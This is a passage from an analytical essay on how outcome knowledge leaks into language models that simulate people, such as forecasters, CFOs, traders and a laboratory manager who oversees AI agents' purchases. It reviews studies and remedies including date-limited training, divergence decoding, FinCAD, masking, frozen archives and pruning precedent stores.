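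| Runs a second model with a later cutoff | The second model refuses more vendors that went on to fail | The second model reads files better |
| Dates the order 2030 and invents a new vendor name | The prediction changes | The vendor already had a reputation in January |
| Adds that it will compare the answers with the outcomes | The predictions move toward the outcomes | The model becomes more cautious in general |

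Suppose the laboratory tries the second test on 100 orders that the manager approved. Half of the vendors later failed, all of them between the two models' cutoffs. The older model refuses 20% of the orders whether or not the vendor failed. The newer one refuses 20% of the orders from vendors that delivered and 46% of those from vendors that failed. Both models read the same files, so warning signs in the files don't easily explain the difference. The laboratory can repeat the comparison on orders whose outcomes came after both cutoffs. If the newer model still refuses more of the orders from vendors that failed, it is probably better at recognizing warning signs. If the difference disappears, the newer model more likely used outcomes it remembered from training.

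A laboratory would struggle to repeat the regression because it has too few orders. The main test reached a *t*-statistic of 3.64 with 91,357 cases. With 500 cases and the same effect size relative to the noise, we would expect a *t*-statistic of about 0.27, indistinguishable from chance. Orders may be less noisy than share prices, but probably not by enough to make up the difference. Changing the date or wording of a prompt is more practical, because the laboratory can give the model the same order a hundred times with each version of the prompt.

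A laboratory would need to do this for the model it plans to use. The newest model in these experiments was GPT-5.1, from late 2025. In Jhang's hindsight experiment, newer models moved slightly away from an outcome when told to set it aside, but the outcome was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same models can set aside something they learned in training.

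## Has leakage been found in models that simulate particular people?

Economists have used language models to simulate people as well as to predict events. Surveys have recorded the expectations of forecasters, executives and consumers for decades, so researchers can compare a simulated answer with a real one from the same date. Some of this work shows leakage. Simulated consumers who were supposed to know nothing that happened after June 2019 mentioned a pandemic, and simulated forecasters lost most of their lead over real ones on data from after the model's training. But none of these studies measures how much leakage changes the agreement between a simulated person and the real one, which a laboratory would need to know before trusting a simulated manager.

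### When a simulation beats the people it simulates

The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks roughly forty economists every quarter to predict 23 figures for the American economy, such as growth and unemployment. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) looked up the participants' education, jobs and employers and had GPT-4o mini play each of them for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. In the prompt, they gave the model the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter, and told it not to use anything from after the survey date.

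The simulated panel was usually more accurate than the real one. For forecasts a year ahead, its median had the smaller average error on 17 of the 22 variables compared. Hansen and colleagues think the model extracts useful information from past human forecasts without repeating the forecasters' biases. Errors for the current quarter were almost nine times as large on average when the prompt left out the personal details, the data and the past forecasts.

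Forecasting more accurately than the person being simulated is a warning sign, though it would be a success for a general forecasting tool. A perfect copy of a forecaster would make the same mistakes and be exactly as accurate. A more accurate copy either uses the same information better than the person did or has information the person lacked.

To check for leakage, the researchers also asked the model to state the actual figures instead of forecasting them. Its average error for real GDP (the economy's output, adjusted for inflation) was 38 times its error when forecasting the current quarter, and they concluded that recall did not explain their results. The test is much less reassuring for other variables, which the model could recall about as well as it could forecast them. The recall error was 1.03 times the forecasting error for unemployment, 1.09 times for consumer price inflation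 and 0.91 times for the three-month Treasury rate.

Even the GDP result does not rule out leakage. A model that cannot reproduce the level of GDP to the nearest billion dollars may still have learned from its training data that output collapsed in the spring of 2020, and that would be enough to improve a forecast.

A test on 2024, which came after the model's training data ended, is more informative. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the simulated median had a smaller error than the human median on 16 of 22 variables in 1999–2023 but on only 7 of 22 in 2024. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could an unusual year. The test covers only four quarters, and none of the differences in 2024 is statistically significant. Hansen and colleagues also report that the best simulated forecasters generally beat the best human ones in 2024. However, the errors they list for the best humans' current-quarter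 and next-quarter forecasts are identical to those for the human median, so they may have compared the best simulated forecasters with a typical human.

In the 2024 results, the simulated panel's average error for the current quarter was 0.00 for eight variables. One was real consumer spending, which exceeds $15 trillion a year and which the human median missed by about $94 billion. Nobody can forecast that figure so precisely, so the prompt may have contained the answer, or the calculation may be wrong. If the prompt did contain the answer, this would show that testing a model on events after its cutoff doesn't protect against leaks in its inputs.

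### Answers that the model could not have read

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, studied a task closer to simulating an overseer, because they could match each simulated answer to one real person's answer. They used 6,075 answers that chief financial officers (CFOs) gave to a survey between 2002 and 2025. In the main question, CFOs rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-5.4 simulate each CFO, gave it a company profile, web search and up to 12 of that person's earlier answers, and told it to ignore everything after the survey date.

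The simulated scores accounted for 27% of the variation in the real ones. The CFOs gave their answers before anyone knew how the economy would do, but knowledge of later events could still have affected the simulated scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page lists the model's knowledge cutoff as August 31, 2025. Only answers from the last four months of the 24-year sample can postdate it, and Graham and colleagues do not report a separate score for them.

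Their main safeguard is that the CFOs' answers were not in the model's training data. Nobody publishes individual answers, and Duke University's contract with OpenAI excludes the survey data from training. This protects well against the model copying a recorded answer, but it doesn't prevent the model from using information about what happened to the economy next. The survey's quarterly reports are also public, so the training data may include how optimistic CFOs were on average.

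Graham and colleagues checked whether knowledge of later events affected the simulated answers to the early 2020 survey. With a cutoff of February 14, just before the pandemic reached the American economy, the simulated CFOs were no gloomier than in the preceding quarters. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one quarter. The researchers also prompted the model to treat a person's earlier answers as a strong guide, which would have kept many scores near their usual level even if knowledge of the pandemic had leaked into the simulation. They say they "cannot fully rule out indirect contamination" and suggest running the simulation live alongside future surveys.

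A recession affects every CFO, so knowledge of it would mostly shift all of a quarter's simulated scores together. Graham and colleagues therefore removed each quarter's average and each company's average from the comparison. Before this adjustment, a simulated score one point higher went with a real answer 0.57 points higher. Afterwards the difference was 0.28 points, which was still statistically significant. The simulation therefore contains some information about individual CFOs that knowledge of a later recession would not easily explain, although the model might also have learned how a particular company fared.

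The simulated CFOs' average score varied more from quarter to quarter than the real average, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points compared with 6.7. That could come from leakage or from the model reacting more strongly to the news of the day. To help separate the two, a sharper test would compare the gap between simulated and real scores in each quarter with how growth later differed from forecasts. If there was leakage, the simulated CFOs should be gloomier than the real ones just before growth fell short of forecasts.

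Private answers also allow another comparison. Suppose a researcher uses a model to predict the results of a hundred social science experiments, half published before the model's cutoff and half unpublished. If the model does much better on the published half, it may have memorized those results. But journals also prefer large, clear effects, which are easier to predict, so the researcher would have to compare experiments with effects of similar size. Equal scores on both halves would show only that the model wasn't repeating memorized answers. A model of the laboratory manager could pass a similar test and still contain information about the bankruptcy.

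### Traders tested after the cutoff

The European Central Bank holds a press conference after its interest-rate meetings, and markets sometimes react sharply. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent 30 traders with different biases and attitudes to risk for each of 293 conferences. The simulated traders read the transcript and forecast interest rates for three maturities. Collodel then compared the spread of their forecasts with how widely market rates moved the next day. The test measures how well the group predicts a market, because the traders are types rather than real individuals.

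Over the whole sample, the correlation was 0.38 for three-month rates, 0.53 for two-year rates and 0.46 for ten-year rates. For the ten conferences after the model's cutoff in January 2025, Collodel pooled the three maturities into 30 observations and found a correlation of 0.43. Collodel takes this as evidence that the model interprets the transcripts instead of remembering what markets did.

That is possible. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* found that scores based on earnings calls still predicted companies' investment after the cutoff. But the 0.43 is hard to compare with the earlier figures because it pools different maturities. Suppose the simulated traders always disagreed by 0.05 points about three-month rates, 0.12 about two-year rates and 0.14 about ten-year rates, whatever the ECB said. Actual longer-term rates also tend to move more, so the pooled correlation would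 be positive even though the simulation didn't distinguish calm conferences from dramatic ones.

The sample is also very small. If the 30 observations were independent, a correlation of 0.43 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7. But three observations from the same conference are not independent, and with only ten independent observations, the range would be about −0.3 to 0.8. The result doesn't show that the simulation got worse after the cutoff, but a large drop is still possible.

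In March 2026, rates moved far more than the simulated traders' disagreement about that month's conference implied, mainly because a conflict in the Middle East had escalated. The simulated traders couldn't have learned from the transcript how markets would react to that. A better test would use conferences before the cutoff when outside news moved the market in the same way. If the simulated traders disagreed unusually strongly about those conferences, they were probably using something other than the transcript.

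### Does deliberation protect against recall?

A committee's public decision can leak into a model's training data more easily than a CFO's private answer, because newspapers report it within minutes. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the committee that sets the Federal Reserve's interest rate. One GPT-4o agent uses market prices to find the probability of a rate change, and another proposes three options. Three more agents, each representing a type of committee member, debate the options and vote. The best version predicted 15 of the 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%).

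Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may include past decisions. They argue that deliberation reduces the problem, because agents that reason about current data outperform models that rely only on what they learned in training. But the deliberating agents run on a model trained on the same data, so they may also recall those decisions. They also receive economic data and market probabilities, which could explain why they outperform a model without them.

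A fair test would give the same model the same inputs with and without the debate, on meetings before and after the model's training cutoff. If the debate helped equally in both periods, it would probably be adding something other than recall. Sixteen meetings are too few for this test. Among the versions that deliberated, the best got 15 meetings right and the other two got 14 each.

The baselines that Hou and colleagues report are also weak. The committee left the rate unchanged at nine of the 16 meetings, so always predicting "no change" would have been right 56% of the time. Their linear regression was right 31% of the time, and an earlier machine-learning method was right 62.5% of the time, one meeting better than always predicting "no change". A more demanding baseline would pick the decision with the highest market-implied probability, since the agents see those probabilities anyway.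 The system also predicted every 2018 decision correctly, which could reflect good reasoning or memory, because GPT-4o's training data surely included news from that year.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning can bring out later knowledge. Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, asked a small reasoning model to answer as a media analyst in June 2010 and say whether Donald Trump had been elected president. It correctly answered "no", but in its reasoning it checked when Trump was elected and noted that it was in 2016, which the analyst couldn't have known.

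In a larger test, Rillo told models that it was June 2019 and asked for an inflation forecast and a list of economic risks for the coming year. Of 250 responses from Qwen3:8b, 0.4% mentioned "COVID-19" or "pandemic" in the answer, and 11.6% did in either the answer or the written reasoning. When the date was June 2018, none did. A pandemic was a conceivable risk in both years, so the difference suggests that the model used information about when the pandemic began.

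Rillo also reports a much higher figure, 95.6%, from a longer list of words that included "supply chain". That list overcounts, since it matched 79.6% of the responses dated June 2018, when supply chains were already an ordinary business concern. The shorter list is better evidence of leakage, though it misses any response that reflects the pandemic without naming it.

### Subtracting one simulated person from another

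Some researchers try to cancel leakage instead of preventing it. Stevanović had language models forecast inflation for 2021 while playing either an experienced economist who had worked through the oil shocks of the 1970s or a young one whose career began in the mid-2000s. Stevanović tested whether that experience raised the forecasts. Both models had read about the actual surge in inflation, so comparing their forecasts was meant to cancel the effect of that knowledge.

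Write *μ*<sub>E</sub> and *μ*<sub>Y</sub> for the forecasts that the experienced and young economists would give without leakage, and *λ*<sub>E</sub> and *λ*<sub>Y</sub> for the amounts that leakage adds. The difference between the forecasts is then

(*μ*<sub>E</sub> + *λ*<sub>E</sub>) − (*μ*<sub>Y</sub> + *λ*<sub>Y</sub>) = (*μ*<sub>E</sub> − *μ*<sub>Y</sub>) + (*λ*<sub>E</sub> − *λ*<sub>Y</sub>).

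If leakage adds the same amount to both forecasts, the last term is zero and the difference is correct however large the leakage is. Stevanović's argument for this assumption is that the same model, with the same training data, simulates both economists and receives the same instructions and economic figures for each, so only a short biography differs.

The assumption fails if the biography changes what the model recalls. The experienced economist's biography mentions the oil embargo and the stagflation of the 1970s, and articles about inflation in 2021 often drew comparisons with both. This biography could therefore trigger more recall of 2021 than the young economist's does. Stevanović recognizes this risk but points out that the gap between the two forecasts shrank as more of the year's data became available. The information the model memorized about 2021 stays the same throughout, so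 differences in recall should not make the gap shrink.

Much of that shrinkage is just arithmetic. The forecasts are averages for the whole year, and the model receives the actual figures for the months that have already passed. By the October test, the two economists could disagree about only three of the 12 months. Spreading the gap over the months they still had to forecast gives a different picture:

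| Data available up to | Experienced | Young | Gap in yearly average | Months left to forecast | Gap per forecast month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 points | 12 | 1.5 points |
| March 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 points | 9 | 2.3 points |
| September 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 points | 3 | 1.5 points |

In October, the economists disagreed about each remaining month as much as they had in January. The shrinking gap in the yearly average is therefore weak evidence about whether the biographies triggered different memories. Stevanović's other evidence is that a neutral economist without a biography always gave a forecast between the other two, but that would also happen if one biography strengthened the model's memory of 2021 and the other weakened it.

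The assumption also fails if leakage pulls each forecast part of the way toward the outcome. Inflation averaged 6.93% in 2021. If leakage had moved the January forecasts a fifth of the way toward that figure, they would have been 3.1% and 1.3% without it, and the true gap would be 1.8 points instead of 1.45. If it had moved them halfway, the young economist's original forecast would have been −2.1%, which is hard to believe. Any such pull was therefore probably modest in January, and it would have made the gap look too small.

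When simulated overseers make yes-or-no decisions, a leak can also shrink the difference between them, even if it is equally strong for each. Suppose a cautious manager has a 10% chance of approving an order and a bold one has a 50% chance. News of the bankruptcy then leaks and lowers both managers' log-odds of approval by 2. Their chances of approving the order drop to about 1.5% and 12%, so the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 10.

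Even if the assumption holds exactly, the method only estimates how two simulated people differ. It could help a laboratory find out whether its model treats one manager as more cautious than another, but not whether either manager would have approved the reagent order.

### Good averages with little about the individual

Even without leakage, a simulation can score well and contain little information about the person. Besides looking for mentions of the pandemic, Rillo compared simulated consumers with participants in a large American survey of expectations. A small language model, llama3:8b, played 200 people with the age, income, education and other characteristics of real participants. It forecast inflation and house prices in 13 monthly rounds from June 2022 to June 2023, usually after reading a local news article.

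The average simulated inflation forecast followed the real average well, with a correlation of 0.76. But when Rillo measured how much of the variation came from lasting differences between people and how much from changes over time, the simulation looked nothing like the survey:

| Share of variation in inflation forecasts explained by | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Which person answered | 47.2% | 6.0% |
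| Which month it was | 1.8% | 36.9% |

Real people who expect high inflation tend to keep expecting it, while the simulated people mostly changed their expectations together. If 200 simulated people followed the monthly trend and otherwise answered at random, chance differences between their averages would explain about 5% of the variation, so the 6% is barely more than chance would produce. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the survey data cover more than a decade and the simulation only about a year, but that can't explain such a large difference.

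Leakage doesn't seem to explain the lack of variety, because the simulated people still agreed with one another in the three months after the model's cutoff. Rillo found similar results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A laboratory with ten managers could easily miss this lack of variety. If a simulation correctly predicts that they will approve fewer orders in May, its average will look excellent even if it can't tell which managers will refuse.

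The simulated forecasters show a similar weakness. When Hansen and colleagues left out the personal details but kept the data and past forecasts, forecast errors rose by an average of only 14% for the current quarter and 6% for forecasts a year ahead. The survey is anonymous, so they couldn't check whether a simulated economist matched the real one.

The CFO study shows what helps. Graham and colleagues ran the simulation on the same 3,594 answers with different information in the prompt:

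| What the model received | Variation in real answers explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile and web search | 10% |
| The person's earlier answers | 31% |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 36% |
| All of these | 38% |

Most of the model's information about a CFO came from that CFO's earlier answers. Without those answers, the model also gave different people very similar scores. The spread of its scores was about a quarter of the real spread for first-time participants, compared with 90% for those who had answered before.

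But a language model may not be necessary to use this history. Suppose half of the variation in people's answers comes from lasting differences between them and the rest is unpredictable. Averaging *n* of a person's earlier answers would then explain

*R*² = *n*/(2(*n* + 1))

of the variation in the next one. That is 33% with two earlier answers, 42% with five and 45% with ten. In their full sample, Graham and colleagues' simulation explained 33% when it had one to three earlier answers and 49% when it had more. The simple average would get most of the way there without knowing anything about the economy or the company.

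Graham and colleagues checked that the model was not just repeating the CFO's last answer. The model's score still helped predict the new answer after they controlled for the last one. But the model had up to 12 earlier answers, and an average of several usually predicts better than the latest one alone, so the average would be a fairer baseline. Their results with company averages removed suggest that the model adds something beyond that average, but don't show how much more accurate the model's predictions are.

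For the laboratory manager, the equivalent baseline would be her past approval rate for similar orders. If she has approved 18 of her last 20 prepayments, 90% agreement with her is little evidence that a model understands her judgment, even if the model has never seen an outcome.

### Simulated overseers of AI agents

Nobody seems to have tested a simulated overseer of AI actions with controls like these. The study of the permission assistant described at the start involved no real outcomes, so it can't show how the assistant would behave with access to them.

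The CFO study's design is the most suitable to copy, because it compares each prediction with an answer that a particular person gave before the outcome was known. An AI agent's supervisor would be harder to study this way. The CFOs answered the same question every quarter for years, while a supervisor gets a different question each time and may never see most of the agent's actions.

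## Can outcome knowledge be kept out of the model and its inputs?

A model told to ignore everything after January 12 still uses much of what it learned about later events, and subtracting one simulated person's output from another's cancels the effect of that knowledge only under strong assumptions. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself by training models on old text only, correcting a model's output while it answers, and hiding the names that connect a case to later news. These methods address what the model learned in training, so the search results and stored cases it reads during the test need separate protection.

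### Models trained only on old text

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Training each model took about 2,000 hours on an A100 chip. They sorted web pages by when a crawler copied them, not by the date printed on the page. A copy made in 2015 can't contain news from 2016, even if somebody edits the original later.

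A model also needs example questions and answers to learn to follow instructions, and examples written by a modern model could contain modern knowledge. Yan and colleagues used a modern model to write them, but restricted it to words from a source page of the right year, plus connecting words such as conjunctions and pronouns. A program discarded any example that broke this rule. They then tested how well the trained models predicted company headlines from each quarter. Predictions became steadily worse after each model's cutoff, as expected if the models had no later knowledge.

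These models also make it possible to estimate how much knowledge of the future helps. Yan and colleagues had them rate 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for a company's share price. Each year's headlines first went to the model that stopped at the end of the previous year, which gave a clean rating *s*<sub>f</sub>. The 2024 model then rated all of them, which gave a possibly leaky rating *s*<sub>b</sub>. The regression for the next day's return was

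*r* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>f</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>b</sub> − *s*<sub>f</sub>) + company and date effects + error.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the second term was associated with a return 0.264 percentage points higher (*t* = 10.65). Yan and colleagues call this the lookahead premium.

*β*<sub>2</sub> probably overstates the leak. It would still be positive if two clean models rated the same headlines and made independent mistakes, because the second rating would be a useful second opinion. The difference is smaller in a simpler comparison, where a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with 28.3 basis points of return for the clean model and 33.0 for the 2024 model. Estimating *β*<sub>2</sub> on headlines from after both models' cutoffs would show how much of the premium comes from the second opinion.

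Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of web text in chronological order. They saved a copy after each year's text, so one training run produced yearly versions from 2013 to 2024. They used these versions to turn news articles into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and built share portfolios from the embeddings. The date-limited versions did at least as well as the final version, which was trained on text from the whole period.

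But when Yan and colleagues asked the same 4-billion-parameter model to rate headlines, they measured a premium of 40.1 basis points. Whether a leak affects the results may therefore depend on how the tester uses the model. A simulated overseer gives a direct answer, which is closer to rating a headline than to producing an embedding.

### Could such a small model play a skilled manager?

Kelly and colleagues argue that a large enough model loses little performance when later text is left out of its training data. Across seven tests of reasoning and language understanding, their model averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, a similarly sized model with no date limit. Their model nearly matched Gemma on everyday physical reasoning (78.9% and 80.0%) but was far behind on harder science questions (35.1% and 54.9%). After further training to follow instructions, it averaged only 31.3%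 on a test of simple requirements such as length limits and required keywords.

The DatedGPT models scored between 23% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which random guessing would score about 25%. Both families can also read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. The manager's purchasing rules, the vendor's accounts and a dozen of her earlier decisions would not fit. In the CFO study, a person's earlier answers supplied most of the useful information, so this limit alone makes a convincing simulation unlikely.

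Larger date-limited models exist, but their training data ends much too early. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, including one with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. The largest it compares is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 and planned to follow it with a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

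Talkie also shows how a date limit can fail. It can give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but later information can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. They also used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this kind of feedback shapes its behavior.

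Small date-limited models may be more useful for detecting leakage than for simulating overseers. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents its own series, which begins with a cutoff of 1999, as a conservative benchmark and not as a rival to current models. Such a series would suit tests that compare two models with different cutoffs. Its yearly versions share a design, so any difference in their answers is less likely to come from a difference in general ability. But the result would apply only to models of that size, because a much larger model may have memorized details that a small one did not, such as a small vendor's bankruptcy.

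### Correcting the output of a large model

Training a model at the current frontier for every test date would be far too expensive. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose using small models to correct a large one. They call the method divergence decoding, and it works like this:

1. Train one small model on the information that the large model should forget, such as news after a certain date.
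2. Train a second small model on information that the large model should keep, such as news from before that date.
3. Each time the large model is about to choose a token, have all three models score every possible token.
4. Lower the large model's score for tokens that the first small model favors more than the second does, and raise it for tokens that the second favors more.
5. Choose the token from the corrected scores, and repeat for the next one.

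If *P* is the large model's probability for a token, *p* is the probability from the model trained on what should be forgotten, and *q* is the probability from the other small model, the corrected probability is

*Q̂* ∝ *P* · (*q*/*p*)<sup>α</sup>,

where *α* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model says "refuse" with a probability of 90% because it remembers the bankruptcy. The small model that read the later news says "refuse" with a probability of 80%, and the other with a probability of 50%. With *α* = 1, the large model's probability drops to 69%. With *α* = 1.5, it drops to 53%. The tester doesn't know which is closer to what the large model would have said without the news. Choosing the *α* that best matches the manager's answers would be another way of tuning on the test set.

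Merchant and Levy tested the method on company mergers that Gemma 3 27B had memorized. From 294 large deals, they kept 41 that it could usually name and that the 4-billion-parameter version mostly couldn't. They split these into two sets and trained one small model on each. Then they told the large model that it was the end of the year before the deal and asked which companies a given buyer might acquire. It named significantly fewer of the real targets from the set it was supposed to forget.

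The correction reduced the large model's general ability only slightly, lowering its MMLU score from 77.9% to 77.6%. A second version, which bans the most suspicious tokens, lowered the score to 75.1%. Running two 4-billion-parameter models alongside a 27-billion-parameter model adds about 30% to the computation for each token.

In another test, the large model picked airline shares. The correction reduced the influence of reports from 2014 to 2016 in favor of those from 2022 to 2024, so it removed outdated knowledge rather than knowledge of the future.

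The merger test favored the method because Merchant and Levy knew exactly which facts to remove. A laboratory may not know which articles about its vendors the model was trained on. Even if the model names fewer real targets, a memory may still influence its yes-or-no decisions. Formatting can also distort the method's results. If one small model predicts that a list will start with a company's name and the other predicts a stock symbol, their scores will differ for reasons unrelated to dates.

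### Subtracting the model's own memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, avoid the small models by running the same model twice. Their method, FinCAD, first searches for an instruction that makes the model recall as accurately as possible whether share prices rose or fell on past dates. During a test, one run reads the full financial file, and the other gets only the company, the date and the instruction to remember. FinCAD then combines their token scores:

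corrected score = (1 + *α*) · score with the file − *α* · score from memory.

FinCAD varies the correction strength *α* by company and date. A model may be confident about Nvidia because it has memorized what happened to the shares in 2018, which is leakage, or because it has a general favourable bias toward the company, which is not. FinCAD therefore makes a large correction when the model's confidence varies a lot from date to date and is unusually high on the date in question.

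The correction cut the simulated returns of two 14-billion-parameter models on five famous shares from 2010 to 2020, by an average of 45% for Qwen2.5 and 19% for Phi-4. A method that made the models worse at trading could also cut returns, so Li, Wang and Ma repeated the test on 2025, after both models' cutoffs. Phi-4's results didn't change, and Qwen's average return rose by 1.8%.

In 2025, *α* was zero for Phi-4 on every trading day and for Qwen on three of the five shares, so that check shows that the correction mostly switches off when there is nothing to remember, but not that it is harmless when it is on. On general tests with the correction held at a fixed strength, average accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points for four of five models. The fifth lost 21.3 points on a set of math problems.

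They also asked whether the models that traded best in 2010–2020 were the ones that traded best in 2025. Across eleven models, the average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was:

| Method applied to the 2010–2020 test | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |
| Hiding company names | 0.547 |
| A stricter instruction to ignore later events | 0.482 |

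A laboratory that wants to use old orders to choose among several models needs this kind of agreement. But the improvement is modest, and it was measured on eleven models, one share index and a single year of later data. Li, Wang and Ma say that FinCAD only partially removes memorized outcomes.

To use FinCAD for a simulated overseer, a laboratory would need to write a new instruction that gets the model to recall what happened to vendors, and would need examples with known outcomes to develop that instruction. Like divergence decoding, FinCAD needs the model's scores for individual tokens, so it can't be used as designed through a service that returns only text.

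### Hiding names and dates

Masking needs no access to the model's internals. The tester replaces a name such as "Kodak" with "Company 1" and removes the date, so that the model can't easily connect the case with later news. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes two versions. In the simpler one, a program finds names and replaces them with placeholders. In the other, a language model also paraphrases the surrounding text, because an unusual product or a well-known dispute can identify a company without its name.

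Hiding a company's name removes the influence of the model's general knowledge about the company as well as its memory of the outcome. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) describes a "distraction effect", in which this general knowledge interferes with reading the news. In one example, the model rated a headline as good news for Google, but correctly called it neutral once the name was removed. In the paper's trading test, masked headlines did better than the originals even in the period that the model's training data covered. A tester who sees no drop in the score after masking therefore can't conclude that nothing had leaked, because removing the distraction may have offset the loss of leaked information.

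Masking can cause a more serious loss of information in longer texts. *Anonymization and Information Loss* finds that for earnings calls, this loss matters more than the look-ahead bias that masking is meant to prevent.

Masking destroys some of the information a model needs to predict the overseer's decisions. The manager knew the vendor's name in January. If she refused because a colleague at another university had complained about that vendor, a model that sees only "Vendor 1" can't reproduce her reasoning. Dates matter to her too, since she may be stricter near the end of a budget year. Masking can also fail to stop a leak when an event affected everyone. A model that recognizes the spring of 2020 from a shortage of gloves can expect late deliveries without knowing any vendor's name.

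The tester can put some of this back in neutral terms, such as "a vendor that the laboratory has used twice without problems" or "six weeks before the end of the budget year", but each added detail makes the case easier to recognize. To check the masking, the tester can ask a separate model to name the vendor from the masked file. If it can, the masking has failed, although a model that can't name the vendor may still recognize the period.

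### Search results that contain the future

The audit by El Lahib and colleagues showed that a date filter doesn't keep later information out of search results, and the problem is worse for older questions. On Google, 46% of the pages retrieved for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Older pages have had more time to change. Checking a page's own date doesn't solve this, since some sites don't change the date when they update the page.

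Rankings that reflect later events are harder to repair, because the leak does not come from any single page. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an older search model, and acknowledge that the results may be much worse.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defenses: it filters searches by date, has a language model discard results whose content seems too recent, stops other tools from returning later data, and blocks the websites that settle the questions. The language-model filter will miss some leaks. In El Lahib and colleagues' audit, a language model and human reviewers gave the same leakage score to only 76% of a sample of documents, though when they disagreed, they usually differed by one level.

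Paleka and colleagues point out that discarding a page can also remove legitimate earlier information. Suppose the vendor's website advertised record sales in January and carried a bankruptcy notice by May. Removing the page hides the notice, but also the sales claim that may have persuaded the manager.

A frozen archive preserves text as it stood at an earlier date. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes one containing about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, with software that returns only those written before a chosen date. Nine models were tested on 216 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Access to the archive improved Brier scores, where lower is better, for eight of them. The best result fell from 0.234 to 0.179, so retrieval can help without obvious leaks.

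The size of that gain is uncertain because outcomes influenced the choice of questions. Ye and colleagues had a language model look for earlier evidence supporting the answer that turned out to be right, and kept only the questions for which it found strong evidence. This probably excluded many questions on which Reddit users were confidently wrong. The archive also ranks posts with a search model from 2025, so associations learned from later text could still affect which old posts come first.

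A laboratory avoids most of these problems if it saves a copy of each case file when the decision is made and the copy keeps the search results in their original order. For orders that predate these copies, a frozen archive is the next best source, though it won't contain the laboratory's own emails.

### Past decisions that resemble the test case

Developers often let a simulated overseer consult a record of earlier decisions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, measured how strongly such records affect a model's answer. They wrote requests under nine public policies, such as the refund rules of the game store Steam, and kept 65 on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave different answers on different tries. The model then decided each request again after reading three past cases, which were near-copies of the request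 with one to five details changed.

One customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its cooperative mode. The model approved the request in none of six tries when the three past cases ended with "deny", and in all six when only those endings were changed to "approve".

In the experiment that compared different kinds of past cases, the average results were:

| Past cases shown | Rise in approval when recorded decisions change from "deny" to "approve" | 95% interval |
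|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the request | 42.7 points | 31.5 to 53.4 |
| Near-copies of another request under the same policy | 9.0 points | 0.0 to 16.5 |

Other models also followed the recorded decisions. On close calls, the effect of near-copies was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna with the public policies and 30.9 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 with invented ones. For requests not selected as close calls, Yao and colleagues tested only near-copies of other requests, and the effect was about 4 points.

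The experiment suggests how strongly a later decision could leak an outcome, although its records were past decisions rather than outcomes and the researchers changed them deliberately. If the store shows that the manager refused in May to prepay the same vendor for the same reagent, the model will probably lean toward "refuse" on the January order, even if its input never mentions the bankruptcy.

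Purging by time should remove the May case, but only if its recorded date is right. A resubmitted order may carry the date of the original, and somebody may have revised an old answer after the vendor failed. Since one near-copy could decide a close case, the tester should remove all near-duplicates of the test orders from the store, whatever their dates. A search for identical text won't find them, because the near-copies in the experiment differed in up to five details, so the tester has to compare vendor, product, amount and terms.

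This makes the test somewhat harder than real use, where the manager may have answered a similar question the month before. The tester can run the model again, including the near-duplicates whose early dates are certain, and report that score separately.

Deleting the recorded decisions and keeping the facts would not be enough. When Yao and colleagues showed a model near-copies of a request without their decisions, it approved the request 29 points *less* often if the near-copies deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak beside cases that deserved approval. To catch wrong records, they also had a model decide each stored case again before showing it. With a quarter of the records wrong, this reduced their measure of the resulting shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of their 70% target. This method would also suit a simulated overseer badly,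 because it replaces the manager's decisions with a model's.

### Testing on new orders instead

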